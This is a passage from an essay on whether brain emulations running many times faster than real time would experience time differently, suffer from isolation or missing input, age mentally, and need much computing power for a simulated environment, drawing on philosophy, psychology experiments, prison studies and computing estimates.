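The other candidate is the number of frames. Some evidence suggests that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. People watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. In other experiments, people watched a stream of lines containing small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled out in their perception if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were closer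 together. This would make sense if the brain had finished one frame and started another between the second and third shifts.

Some researchers link the frames to the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 12 cycles a second. In one experiment, speeding up or slowing down this rhythm with a weak alternating current changed people's judgements of duration. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has proposed that an event's felt duration depends on how many frames it takes up. At ten frames a second, a year contains about 316 million frames. An emulation at k = 1,000 would go through the same number in 8.8 hours. If so, its year would again feel like a year.

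### Whether experience has a pace of its own

Both theories assume that felt duration consists of something we could count. Lee doubts that a long stretch of experience has any such built-in length. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. Slowly's experience of something lasting one second is the same as Quickly's experience of something lasting two. If Slowly watches a two-hour film and Quickly watches the same film sped up to last one hour, their experiences might match at every point. Lee infers that we do not feel the rate at which experience passes, as measured by an outside clock. A mind in joint speedup is like Quickly watching the sped-up film, except that its body and clocks also run faster.

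Lee argues against explaining the difference between Quickly and Slowly by a phenomenal metric, his term for an internal measure of length that experience itself has. One of his main arguments is that if there were a single metric, an illusion that stretches time for one sense should stretch it for the others. But when an unexpected sound seems to last longer than it did, a flickering light does not seem to flicker more slowly. Another argument rests on his view that the stream of experience consists of brief episodes, each of which presents a short period all at once. A single episode can present a tone as long, but there is nothing beyond the episodes that could give an hour its felt length.

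Finally, Lee argues that we can't save the metric by equating it with the amount of information in experience. Closing our eyes removes much of that information without making time seem to speed up. We perceive timing much more precisely by hearing than by vision, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear. The brain may use the flow of information as a clue to how much time has passed, but then the feeling of duration comes from whatever process interprets that clue.

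On Lee's account, an experience has a felt length only in retrospect. An emulation that looks back on its year at k = 1,000 would have the same impression as one that lived it at k = 1, so the two years feel equally long. He admits that this is hard to accept for pain. Making a long pain seem short afterwards would change its felt length, but hardly anyone would think this made the pain much better.

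A simpler view is that an experience is a sequence of states, which has an order but no speed. A game of chess consists of the same moves whether the players take an hour or a month. Supporters can point to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which specifies which state follows which but not how long each step takes. Mogensen thinks this relies too heavily on a known weakness of the model. Critics have long complained that it leaves out time, and defenders of computational theories have responded by adding assumptions about how long the brain needs for each operation. Consciousness happens in time, so a theory that omits time is presumably incomplete. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a complete theory would imply that the fast year feels shorter. The missing facts might concern the relative durations of the steps, which stay the same when the whole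 process speeds up.

### The evidence from flickering lights

Animal minds may already run at different paces. The most often cited evidence is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* (Jason Schukraft, Rethink Priorities, 2020) compares this rate across 70 species. It ranges from about 7 to 200 flashes a second, and roughly two-thirds of the species have a lower rate than humans.

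| Animal | Flashes per second at which a light looks steady | Relative to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 80 | 1.3 |
| Ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.4 |

If these figures measured felt duration, an hour would feel about ten times as long to a flycatcher as to a leatherback turtle. The figures may have some connection to felt duration. Sharper vision uses more energy, so evolution should favour it only in animals that can use the extra detail. If an animal has to make conscious decisions about what it sees, the rest of its mind probably has to keep up with its eyes.

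The table gives some reason for doubt, since it would be odd for a salmon's hour to feel more than twice as long as a trout's. The frequency also falls in dim light, but life doesn't feel faster when we turn down the lights. A fly becomes harder to follow in a dark room, yet the pitch of its buzz stays the same. An animal also doesn't need to be conscious of what its eyes detect. We pull a hand off a hot stove before we feel the pain, and a fly's pursuit of its prey may work similarly.

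David Eagleman and his colleagues tested whether people see faster when time seems to slow down by dropping 20 volunteers 31 metres in free fall. Afterwards the volunteers estimated that their own fall had lasted 36% longer than other people's. During the fall, however, they were no better at reading digits on a display that alternated slightly too fast to see. This suggests that the extra time was in their memory of the fall, or at least that their vision had not sped up. The volunteers knew they were safe, though, so the fall may not have been much like a real accident. In another experiment, however, when people were about to make a fast reaching movement, flicker seemed slower to them and they detected more letters in a rapid series.

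Rethink Priorities estimated about a 40% chance that, under ideal conditions, flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks felt time. The estimate combines a 71% chance that species differ in felt time with a 55% chance that the frequency tracks the difference if they do.

We would learn very little from giving an emulation the flicker test. In joint speedup, a simulated light would look steady at 60 flashes per simulated second, as it would to any human. Measured from outside, that is 60,000 flashes a second at k = 1,000, but we could work this out from k alone. Unlike with a bird, we know that the rest of an emulation's mind is as fast as its eyes, because the computer speeds up everything by the same factor, but we still don't know how that affects felt duration.

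### An hour of pain in a second, or in a year

Suppose a computer simulates an hour of steady pain, along with everything else in the mind and its surroundings, in one second. Another computer takes a year to simulate the same hour.

| | Computed in one second | Computed in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup factor k | 3,600 | about 1/8,800 |
| Steps of 0.1 milliseconds | 36 million | 36 million |
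| Outside time per step | 28 nanoseconds | 0.88 seconds |
| Frames, at ten per simulated second | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| The mind's own estimate afterwards | about an hour | about an hour |

The only difference between the two runs is that the slow one lasts 31.6 million times longer by the outside clock. On either theory Mogensen considers, both runs feel like an hour. But Mogensen denies that felt duration in itself affects how bad a pain is, if the pain's intensity and clock duration stay the same. So the pain could feel equally long in both runs and still be much worse in the slow one.

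He argues that felt duration stops seeming important once we have a theory of what it is. If it is the speed of our thoughts relative to outside events, it is unclear why faster thoughts should make a pain worse, unless they also make it more intense. If it is the number of frames, we need to know why dividing the same pain into more frames should matter. A mind with continuous experience also seems possible. It would have no frames to count, but an hour of pain would surely still be worse for it than a second.

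Mogensen finds two ways the number of frames could matter. More frames might reveal brief peaks of pain that fewer frames would average out. Or each frame might be a short burst of pain followed by a gap, so that more frames would fill more of the hour with pain. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing all the gaps multiplies the total by 1 + y/x, or five for 20-millisecond bursts and 80-millisecond gaps. Neither idea makes the one-second run as bad as an hour at normal speed, because the run has the same simulated detail, and so no extra peaks, and its bursts shrink along with its gaps.

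Many people have the opposite intuition about cases like this. Lee asks us to choose between two equally intense pains, each lasting an hour, one of which comes after all our neural processing has doubled in speed. He thinks most of us would choose the hour at normal speed, because the other would feel like two hours. Mogensen's own example is Simone. All her neural activity is recorded throughout her life and then simulated, in less than an hour on some computers and over decades on others. If the simulated Simones can't tell their lives apart, it seems their pains must be equally bad.

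Mogensen replies that we can't say whether two experiences are indistinguishable until we have decided which moments to compare. If we compare them by the clock, the fast and slow Simones are soon living through completely different parts of her life. If we compare them by subjective time, we have assumed that subjective time is what counts. If we only require some way of pairing the moments so that the two in each pair can't be told apart, then a perfectly uniform pain lasting one second is indistinguishable from one lasting two, since we can pair each moment t in the first with the moment 2t in the second. The two-second pain is surely worse, so indistinguishable pains needn't be equally bad.

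Lee reached the same puzzle from the opposite starting point. On his view, a uniform pain lasting 5 minutes feels intrinsically no different from one lasting 15. He calls this consequence paradoxical but accepts it.

The example of the two pains works less well for a digital mind. At k = 1, a one-second pain takes 10,000 steps and a two-second pain takes 20,000, so we can't pair the steps one to one. The fast and slow versions of the hour each take 36 million steps, so we can pair those. But the number of steps can't be the right measure of pain, because a programmer who halved the time step would double the number without making anybody suffer twice as much. A better measure is the number of steps multiplied by the simulated time each one covers, which gives an hour in both runs. Mogensen could still ask why simulated time should matter more than real time. In a working-paper version of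 his article, he gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally, and that something else explains why longer pains are worse.

Measuring pain by the outside clock causes a problem when the hardware waits between steps. To spread the hour over a year, an engineer could keep the fast chip, which computes a step in 28 nanoseconds, and make it wait 0.88 seconds before starting the next. If the mind feels nothing while the chip waits, it is in pain for a total of one second, as in the fast run. If the pain continues through the waits, anyone could prolong an emulation's headache by pausing the computer. The engineer could also install a slower chip that takes the full 0.88 seconds to compute each step. If waiting doesn't hurt, the mind on the slower chip would suffer 31.6 million times longer by the clock than the mind on the fast chip with waits, although both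 would reach the same states at practically the same moments throughout the year.

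## Isolation, missing input and waiting

Myers's second objection was that a fast mind would have nothing to perceive. Without "a vastly sped up model of the whole universe", Myers wrote, the result would be a brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank, and a human brain without any input or output would go insane. The conclusion follows if three things are true:

1. A human mind needs a body and regular sense input to stay sane.
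2. Input from the live world arrives k times too slowly to meet that need.
3. Nobody could supply a substitute at the mind's own pace.

Most of Myers's critics accepted that a mind needs a body and senses. Andrew G. expected an emulation without sensation to go mad quickly. Ranum suggested that an emulated brain with no heartbeat signal might panic because its heart seemed to have stopped, or feel severe pain in phantom limbs. Visual input from a virtual world would also have to arrive in the form the brain's visual system evolved to handle. These are good reasons to simulate a body, but they apply equally at k = 1.

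Myers was also right that live input is too slow. At k = 1,000, a four-second spoken sentence lasts more than an hour for the listener.

Shulman replied that a fast mind doesn't have to depend on live input, because its virtual environment is sped up along with it. Shulman conceded that the mind could not interact with the outside world in real time. It could still exchange text, audio and video files with slower minds, and play their recordings at its own speed.

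The files solve the problem of pace, but the outside world still produces news at the same rate. At k = 1,000, a daily newspaper comes out once every 2.7 subjective years. At k = 1,000,000, a subjective lifetime of 80 years takes 42 minutes, so almost all of the mind's input would be material people had recorded before it started.

The remaining question is whether anyone could build the virtual environment. Andrew G. replied that it needn't be a whole universe. He thought classical mechanics should be enough to keep a person sane, unless they wanted a physics laboratory, and that a body should be easier to simulate than a brain because it has fewer connections. Ranum doubted that simulating reality well enough to fool a brain could be easier than simulating the brain, which is only one part of reality. But the environment doesn't have to fool its inhabitant, who can benefit from looking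 at trees even while knowing they are simulated. This doesn't settle how much computation an adequate environment would need.

Another commenter, writing as Cuttlefish, raised the harder problem that a normal human environment includes other people. Simulated trees can be crude, but a simulated friend may need a whole mind, and that mind would have to run just as fast.

### What happens to people without input

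If an emulation goes through the same states at any speed, its tolerance for deprivation should depend on subjective time. A subjective week in an empty room should affect an emulation as a week there would affect the original person, and at k = 1,000 that week takes about ten minutes of outside time. Experiments on people are therefore relevant to fast minds, even when little outside time has passed.

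The best-known experiments began at McGill University in Montreal in 1951, when the psychologist Donald Hebb obtained a grant from Canada's Defense Research Board. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, Hebb's colleague Woodburn Heron paid students $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. The students wore goggles that let in only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. One practical aim was to learn why people watching an unchanging radar screen often miss a strange blip when it finally appears.

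Scientific American reported in January 1957 that the students thought less clearly, showed childish emotional responses, hallucinated, and had altered brain waves. None of Hebb's subjects lasted longer than six days, according to *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*, a history of the McGill psychiatrist who later used harsher versions of the method on patients.

The goggles let in plenty of light, so the students lacked change and pattern more than they lacked raw stimulation. A fast mind watching the live world would be in a somewhat similar position, because its view would be full of detail but would hardly ever change.

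It is less clear how much of the McGill effect came from the missing input. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours with a desk, comfortable chairs, a sandwich and iced water. They could move around and hear birds and traffic. For ten of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history beside a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", and pointed out a red alarm button. The experimenter told the other ten that they were a control group. Afterwards the first group differed significantly from the second on several tests that researchers had used to detect sensory deprivation, which suggests that expecting a bad experience was enough to produce some of the symptoms without much deprivation.

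Expectation probably doesn't fully explain the odd perceptions people report during sensory deprivation. Daniel and Mason (2015), in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, tested 46 people and found that these perceptions increased during brief deprivation. Proneness to hallucinations predicted the size of the increase, but suggestibility did not. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, compared a secluded office with a room without light or sound. Their 36 participants reported slightly more perceptual distortions in the office than at baseline, and more again in the dark, silent room. Being alone and lacking input therefore seem to have separate effects, at least over short periods.

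People also pay for sensory deprivation as a way to relax. In flotation therapy, they lie in warm, salty water in a dark, quiet tank or pool. *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018) studied one-hour floats in 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders. The floats minimise what people see, hear, smell, taste and touch, and their sense of temperature, balance and body position. A later trial, *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, randomly assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to weekly floats, floats on a flexible schedule, or sessions in a reclining chair. The weekly group completed 85% of their six floats, which suggests that most of them could tolerate an hour with very little input.

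The benefits may not last. *Flotation Restricted Environmental Stimulation Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Loose, Manuel and colleagues, 2021) compared flotation with a placebo and a waiting list in 99 people with chronic pain. Five float sessions made patients more relaxed in the short term but brought no long-term benefit.

Flotation shows that a mind doesn't break down as soon as its input stops. But it isn't evidence about weeks of deprivation, because a float usually lasts about an hour and the floater can get out. The McGill studies lasted days, but their subjects could leave too. Neither resembles an emulation in joint speedup, which would have a full set of simulated senses.

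They are more relevant if the simulated world fails. Suppose the program that draws the world crashes but the mind keeps running. At k = 1,000, the mind would match the McGill record of six days in under nine minutes, and at k = 1,000,000 in about half a second. Technicians couldn't respond in time. The obvious safeguard is to make the mind's program wait for each update from the world, so that if the world stops, the mind also stops and never notices the gap.

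### What happens to people without company

A mind in a pleasant simulated environment could still be alone. The closest large body of evidence on isolation comes from prisons, where solitary confinement usually means 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell with almost no social contact.

Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 prisoners, about 23% of whom had been in solitary. They pooled five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners, and found that psychological symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse in those exposed to solitary. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average prisoner from solitary had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the comparison group. One large study in the review found that people who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as other released prisoners to die by suicide within a year of release,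 after adjusting for age, convictions, mental health treatment and other factors.

The studies that followed prisoners over time differ on whether people adapt to solitary confinement. In a Danish study, prisoners in solitary stayed anxious and depressed over about three months, while those not in solitary improved. In a Canadian study, prisoners in solitary improved overall during two months.

All of this evidence is observational, and prisons don't choose people for solitary at random. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being sent to solitary as a punishment. It also describes a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, in which the odds of self-harm were about ten times higher for those who had been in punitive solitary. Some of that gap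 may come from differences between the two groups that existed before anyone was sent to solitary.

Besides company, prisoners in solitary lose exercise, education, medical care and control over their day, sometimes including the lights. An emulation could keep most of these. The average effect is also moderate, which suggests that many isolated emulations would be worse off, but not that all of them would go mad. But we can't infer from the prison studies what centuries alone would do, and at k = 1,000,000 a century takes less than an hour of real time.

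Cannell's post imagined a mind at k = 1,000,000 in a dark room with a text terminal. One commenter predicted going mad there and compared it to years of solitary confinement. Cannell thought this was overdramatic, since writers shut themselves away to work, and the mind's position was not so different from being stuck in a basement with an old computer and an internet connection. The commenter replied that a writer who disappears for years is a remarkable recluse, yet the fast mind would match this in a minute or two of real time. Few hermits have gone ten years without human contact, which the mind would do in just over five minutes.

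Cannell agreed that a significant fraction of people would go mad, but not all of them. Only one person needs to be suited to the life, because that person's emulation can be copied, so the reply is stronger than it may seem. But even the most solitary hermits had weather, landscapes and bodies, and most could walk back to the nearest village. Their example is some evidence that people could stand solitude in a good simulated world for years or perhaps decades, but much weaker evidence that they could stand the dark room.

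### Waiting for an answer

Speeding up the environment along with the mind can provide sensations, but it doesn't make people outside respond any faster. A one-minute wait for a human reply lasts about 17 subjective hours at k = 1,000 and nearly two subjective years at k = 1,000,000.

| What the mind is waiting for | Outside time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow web page | 1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
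| A short reply | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| A conversation with 20 such replies | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| An office to reopen after the weekend | 64 hours | 27 days | 7.3 years | 7,300 years |

At k = 10, waiting for a person outside to reply is much like dealing with a slow colleague. At k = 1,000, it is like corresponding by post. At k = 1,000,000, the mind could forget why it asked the question. The person outside doesn't notice the delay, because the fast mind's answers seem to arrive immediately.

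**Companions running at the same speed** are the most natural remedy for isolation. Cannell pointed out that anyone who could build one fast mind could build two or three, and they could talk to each other normally. This should prevent complete isolation, though each companion needs about as much computing power as the first mind, and signal delays limit how far apart their computers can be. The critic expected that such a group would soon care little about humans it could barely talk to.

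That seems plausible, and it matters more for an emulation than for a newly built AI, because an emulated person may have a family outside. At k = 1,000, a week apart for a husband at human speed is 19 years for his emulated wife. New friends at her own speed would keep her from being alone, but they wouldn't replace him.

**Slowing down** lets the mind talk to people outside at k = 1. One of Cannell's readers proposed adding delays to the mind's own program while it waited for an answer, then removing them. The wait goes away, but so does most of the speed. If a mind spends a fraction p of its subjective time at human speed and the rest at k, its average speedup is

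1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ k)

If p is a tenth and k is 1,000, the average is 9.9. Raising k to 1,000,000 only increases it to 10. A mind that spends one subjective hour in a hundred with people outside averages 91 at k = 1,000 and cannot average more than 100 at any k. So a sociable person could run very fast on average only if nearly all of their company were other fast minds.

**Pausing** the mind (k = 0) until a reply comes makes the reply seem to arrive at once. The mind can still run at full speed whenever it has something to think about. A conversation could work by recording each sentence the person outside says, playing it to the mind at a normal subjective pace, and pausing the mind again while the person listens to its answer.

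A mind that pauses or slows down falls behind its fast companions. If it slows to real time for an hour's phone call with its mother while they carry on at k = 1,000, they will live six weeks without it. A paused mind also has to trust somebody to restart it, and keeping it still costs something. AI Impacts explains Hanson's reasoning that a slower emulation needs less computing power but about as much memory, so below a certain speed, slowing down further saves very little.

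**Switching tasks** fills the wait with other work. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined a fast mind that wanted changes to some software, but would have to wait subjective years for the human maintainers to approve them. It could copy the software, spend subjective months improving it alone, and send the maintainers a finished version moments later in real time.

This works well at moderate speeds. Suppose that after each subjective hour of work, every task needs an answer from outside that takes one real minute to arrive. At k = 1,000, the mind would need about 17 other tasks to stay busy, which a well-organised person could probably manage. At k = 1,000,000, it would need almost 17,000, and would work on them for nearly two subjective years before returning to the first task. The critic also asked how many programmers would want to spend months on such a project in solitary confinement,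 and having other tasks to do doesn't prevent loneliness.

### The sealed chamber

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern separates the hardships of speed from those of being shut in. The chamber, from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, gives the two people inside a full year for each day outside, a speedup of 365. Its door opens once a day, so they cannot leave early. They also cannot send messages, and they have only what they brought. Gwern concludes that hardly anyone would find the chamber useful.

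An emulation at k = 365 would avoid many of these problems.

| Hardship | People in the sealed chamber | An emulation with a data link at k = 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question that takes an hour to answer | They wait until the door opens, up to a year | The answer arrives after 15 subjective days |
| Loading a web page that takes one second | They can't | It takes about six minutes |
| Replacing a broken computer, which takes a day | They wait until the door opens, up to a year | It waits a year, unless it pauses |
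| Food and medical care | They must bring a year's supply | It needs only simulated food, and people outside maintain the hardware |
| Finding the pace unbearable | They can't leave | It can slow down to human speed |
| Ageing | Their bodies age a year every day | It has no biological body to age |

The hardships in the last three rows come from the chamber's walls and the occupants' bodies, and speed alone would not cause them. The delays in the first three rows occur because people and machines outside are slow, which opening the door does not change. If a job outside takes a full day, an emulation that keeps running waits as long as somebody who has to sit out the whole year.

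Gwern suspects that sceptics about fast minds are picturing a sealed chamber. That fits Myers's deprivation tank, but it is less fair to the reader who objected to Cannell's dark room, because the value of an open data link depends on the speedup, k. At k = 1,000,000, an answer that takes an hour arrives after 114 subjective years, which is far worse than waiting a year for a door to open. The mind could still read stored files and slow itself down, but at that speed the link would be almost useless for conversation.

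### Growing old at speed

Ageing makes the chamber a poor choice for humans, since a year inside uses up a year of life. Gwern argues that an emulation wouldn't have this problem and could earn a dozen doctorates without spending its best years on them. It wouldn't develop arthritis or heart disease unless somebody chose to simulate them. But its mind would still accumulate experience, which may cause a kind of ageing too.

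Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with subjective age, even on hardware that never wears out. As people get older, they tend to rely more on what they already know and learn new methods more slowly. He compares aging minds to large software systems, which become harder to change as programmers keep adapting them. If he is right, emulations would eventually become uncompetitive at work, and younger copies would replace them.

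Raising k makes this decline arrive sooner by the outside clock, though it doesn't cause it. A subjective career of 40 years takes about two weeks at k = 1,000 and 21 minutes at k = 1,000,000. An employer who bought a fast expert might find them set in their ways by the end of the month.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because in living people experience builds up while brain tissue deteriorates, and we can't easily tell which one makes older people less flexible. Programmers could leave the tissue's decline out of the model, but if learning itself causes the problem, they could prevent it only by limiting what the mind learns. No human has lived much beyond 120 years, so nobody knows whether a healthy brain would stay stable for 200. Running an emulation at k = 1,000 could settle the question in 73 days, but the emulated mind would experience all 200 years.

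One remedy is to restart the mind from a copy saved in the person's prime. If the operators did this every 20 subjective years at k = 1,000, they would restart it about once a week. Each new run would begin with the same flexible mind, but it would know nothing of the previous 20 years beyond what its predecessor had written down. It would not recognize friends made in those years, who would still remember it.

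Someone also has to notice when a mind is deteriorating. A breakdown that develops over a subjective month takes 43 minutes at k = 1,000 and 2.6 seconds at k = 1,000,000. A human supervisor who checks in every few minutes might catch it at k = 1,000, but at k = 1,000,000 the supervisor would have to be a program or another mind running at a similar speed.

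## Whether a simulated environment is cheap beside the mind

Speeding up a mind and its environment together takes enough computing power to run both. In the comments on Myers's 2012 blog post *and everyone gets a robot pony*, Andrew G. wrote that anyone with the computing power to simulate a brain could add a body and an environment without much trouble. Another reader replied that this claim definitely needed a citation.

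He could have cited Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which argued that our senses take in very little information compared with the work a brain does. He could also have cited Sandberg and Bostrom, who five years later added up the computation a simulated body and its surroundings would need.

### The argument from the senses

Bostrom wanted to know whether we might be living in a simulation. To answer that, he needed to estimate how much computing power a very advanced civilisation would use to simulate all of its ancestors in surroundings they would take for real.

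Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. Scaling up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function programmers have already reproduced, gives about 10^14 operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17. The senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, which is between a millionth and a billionth of those figures. Bostrom concludes that simulating what we sense takes negligible computing power compared with simulating the brain.

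Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, reject this inference. They point out that the 10^8 bits are only the size of the input, and that finding the right bits may take far more work than delivering them. They compare this to chess, which has only three possible results. Two bits are enough to record the result of perfect play, but finding that result would take an enormous amount of computation.

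They are right about this, but bandwidth was only part of Bostrom's case. He says that the environment also needs computing power, and that the amount depends on its size and detail. Simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that simulating every atom in the observable universe at normal speed could take more than 10^80 operations per second, against 10^15 to 10^20 for one human mind. If a fast mind really needed a model of the whole universe, as Myers thought, joint speedup would be hopeless. So the defenders have to show that a far smaller world is enough, and how much computing power it would need.

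### Adding up a body and its surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom use two standards for a simulated world. An adequate environment gives the emulation enough input to function and act. In 2008 they thought game engines and online virtual worlds could probably already provide one, though only for sight and sound. A convincing environment is hard or impossible for its inhabitant to tell from reality. An emulated person might need one only for long-term wellbeing, since a merely adequate world could come to feel confining.

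They estimate the computing power needed to fool the senses of a mind running at human speed, measured in TFLOPS (10^12 arithmetic operations per second).

| Part of the simulation | What the computer does | Cost in TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Simulates about 600 muscles as soft tissue | about 100 |
| Vision | Draws 30 realistically lit pictures a second | 518 to 1,037 |
| Hearing | Calculates how the air vibrates in a room 2 metres on each side | up to 16 |
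| Touch | Works out forces on the skin, perhaps thousands of times a second | no figure |
| Smell and taste | Tracks how chemicals spread through the air and mouth | no figure |

The figure for the body comes from a 2005 simulation of 30 arm and shoulder muscles, which took a single processor 240 seconds per frame. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the work by 20 to cover the whole body. Their total looks a little low. If the processor did 3 billion operations per second and the body needs 30 frames per second, the total is about 430 TFLOPS. But a simpler model with 200 rigid bones ran on an ordinary workstation, and an emulation might manage well with a body like that.

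Vision is the largest item in the estimate, which assumes that the computer follows light around the scene by random sampling and draws complete pictures. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the computer could save much of this work by drawing only the detail the retina can use, because we see sharply only in the centre of our view.

The computation needed to simulate sound depends on the size of the room, since this method calculates the vibration of all the air. In a hall 10 metres by 10 metres and 3 metres high, it would take up to 600 TFLOPS, more than the lower estimate for vision. Tracing individual sound rays, much as graphics programs trace light, should take much less.

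The figures in the table total about 630 to 1,150 TFLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude with "several hundred TFLOPS", so they presumably expected some of these savings. They call this a minuscule fraction of what the brain would need.

If "several hundred" means 500 TFLOPS, or 5 × 10^14 operations per second, the environment takes five million operations for each of the 10^8 bits that reach the senses every second. The bandwidth argument gives a very poor estimate of the work involved, as Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard said it would. The environment could still take little computation compared with the mind, but only if the mind needs far more than 5 × 10^14 operations per second.

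### A cheaper mind makes a weaker argument

Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^15 operations per second for a model that simulates neurons in groups, 10^18 for one that tracks the spikes of each neuron, and 10^22 for one that divides every neuron into thousands of compartments and calculates the electrical activity in each. They thought emulation would be possible before the middle of this century if the 10^22 model was detailed enough.

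Other estimates are much lower. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

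The table compares these figures with a computing requirement of 5 × 10^14 for the environment. The last column shows the mind's speed if it shared its computer with the environment, as a percentage of its speed with the whole computer to itself.

| Estimate for the mind | Operations per second at k = 1 | Environment's cost as a share of the mind's | Speed left for the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^13 | 5,000% | 2% |
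| Bostrom's lower figure | 10^14 | 500% | 17% |
| Neurons in groups; also more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 10^15 | 50% | 67% |
| Spikes of each neuron | 10^18 | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| Compartments within each neuron | 10^22 | 0.000005% | practically 100% |

The environment needs only a tiny fraction of the mind's computation under the two most detailed models. If the mind needs 10^15 operations per second, the environment needs half as much, which is manageable but not negligible. At Bostrom's lower figure for the mind, the environment needs five times as much, which doesn't fit his conclusion that simulating brains would take most of the computation. The argument that environments need comparatively little computation therefore gets weaker as the estimate for the mind falls.

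This matters less for emulations than the table might suggest. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match the brain's performance, but an emulation has to reproduce a particular person, which probably takes more. It matters more for AI systems that aren't copies of a brain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, argues that the resources needed to run such a system may have little to do with those needed to emulate a brain, because it could work directly with high-level ideas instead of simulating billions of neurons firing. It isn't clear why such a mind would want a convincing human world, but simulating one could easily take more resources than running the mind.

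Even the top row of the table wouldn't rule out speeding up the mind and environment together. If the environment takes fifty times as much computation as the mind, we need 51 times as many processors, a large but fixed multiple, to run both at the speed we wanted for the mind alone.

### The ratio at higher speeds

Raising k doesn't change that multiple. Suppose each simulated second takes M operations for the mind and E for the environment. At speedup k, each outside second takes kM operations for the mind and kE for the environment. The ratio is

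kE ÷ kM = E ÷ M

For a mind that needs 10^18 operations per simulated second, k = 1,000 takes 10^21 operations per outside second. The environment takes 5 × 10^17, which is still 0.05% of the mind's share. (This is about the total amount of work. Whether a computer can finish each update a thousand times sooner is a separate problem.)

The calculation assumes that the mind and its environment both need computing power in proportion to k, which is reasonable if the level of detail stays the same. The assumption fails for anything that people outside have to make by hand. Suppose a team of designers spends five years building a virtual country that takes 100 hours to explore. At k = 1,000, the inhabitant will have seen all of it after six minutes of outside time. Running the simulation a thousand times faster doesn't help the designers finish the next country any sooner. New places would have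 to come from programs that generate them, or from designers who run as fast as the inhabitant.

### Filling in detail when somebody looks

A simulated world can take little computation, mainly because most of it doesn't have to be simulated in detail. Bostrom suggests leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and storing distant stars in highly compressed form. Ordinary objects near people may need continuous simulation, but the program could generate microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. Similarly, a mansion takes hardly more computation than a hut, since the program only has to render the room its owner is in.

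Inhabitants often do more than look, though. Suppose one saws through a tree and counts 83 rings. The program has to generate the rings before the inhabitant sees them, and they should fit the tree's height, the weather in past years and the photograph of the same tree in a neighbour's album. From then on, the stump must keep its 83 rings. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard stress that the simulated details have to be right for all the inhabitants together, including any who run experiments to check whether the laws of physics hold.

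Bostrom answers that the operators could track what every inhabitant believes, see when someone was about to make an observation, and fill in the detail beforehand. If they made a mistake, they could edit the memories of anyone who had noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation differently.

This is hard to reconcile with one of the main attractions of emulation, which is that we could run a brain without understanding how it works. Operators who have copied a brain neuron by neuron may have no idea how to read its beliefs, let alone edit them. They could more easily record everything its senses receive. At 10^8 bits per second, a subjective year of these records fills about 390 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of each neuron's spikes needs about 8,000 terabytes of memory, so one year of records would add 5%, but 80 years would take up about four times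 as much space as the mind. Compression would greatly reduce the storage needed. Generating the rings from a fixed rule would too, because the same tree would always produce the same rings and the computer would only need to store what the inhabitants had changed.

Simplifying a simulated environment to save computation can also make it less reliable. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that simulations that use less computation may be worse at controlling their glitches.

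But most of this effort goes into deceiving people. Bostrom needs inhabitants who never suspect anything, because his question is whether we could be among them. An inhabitant who already knows that the forest is simulated can report tree rings that don't match the photograph as a software flaw, or ignore them.

### Worlds that forget

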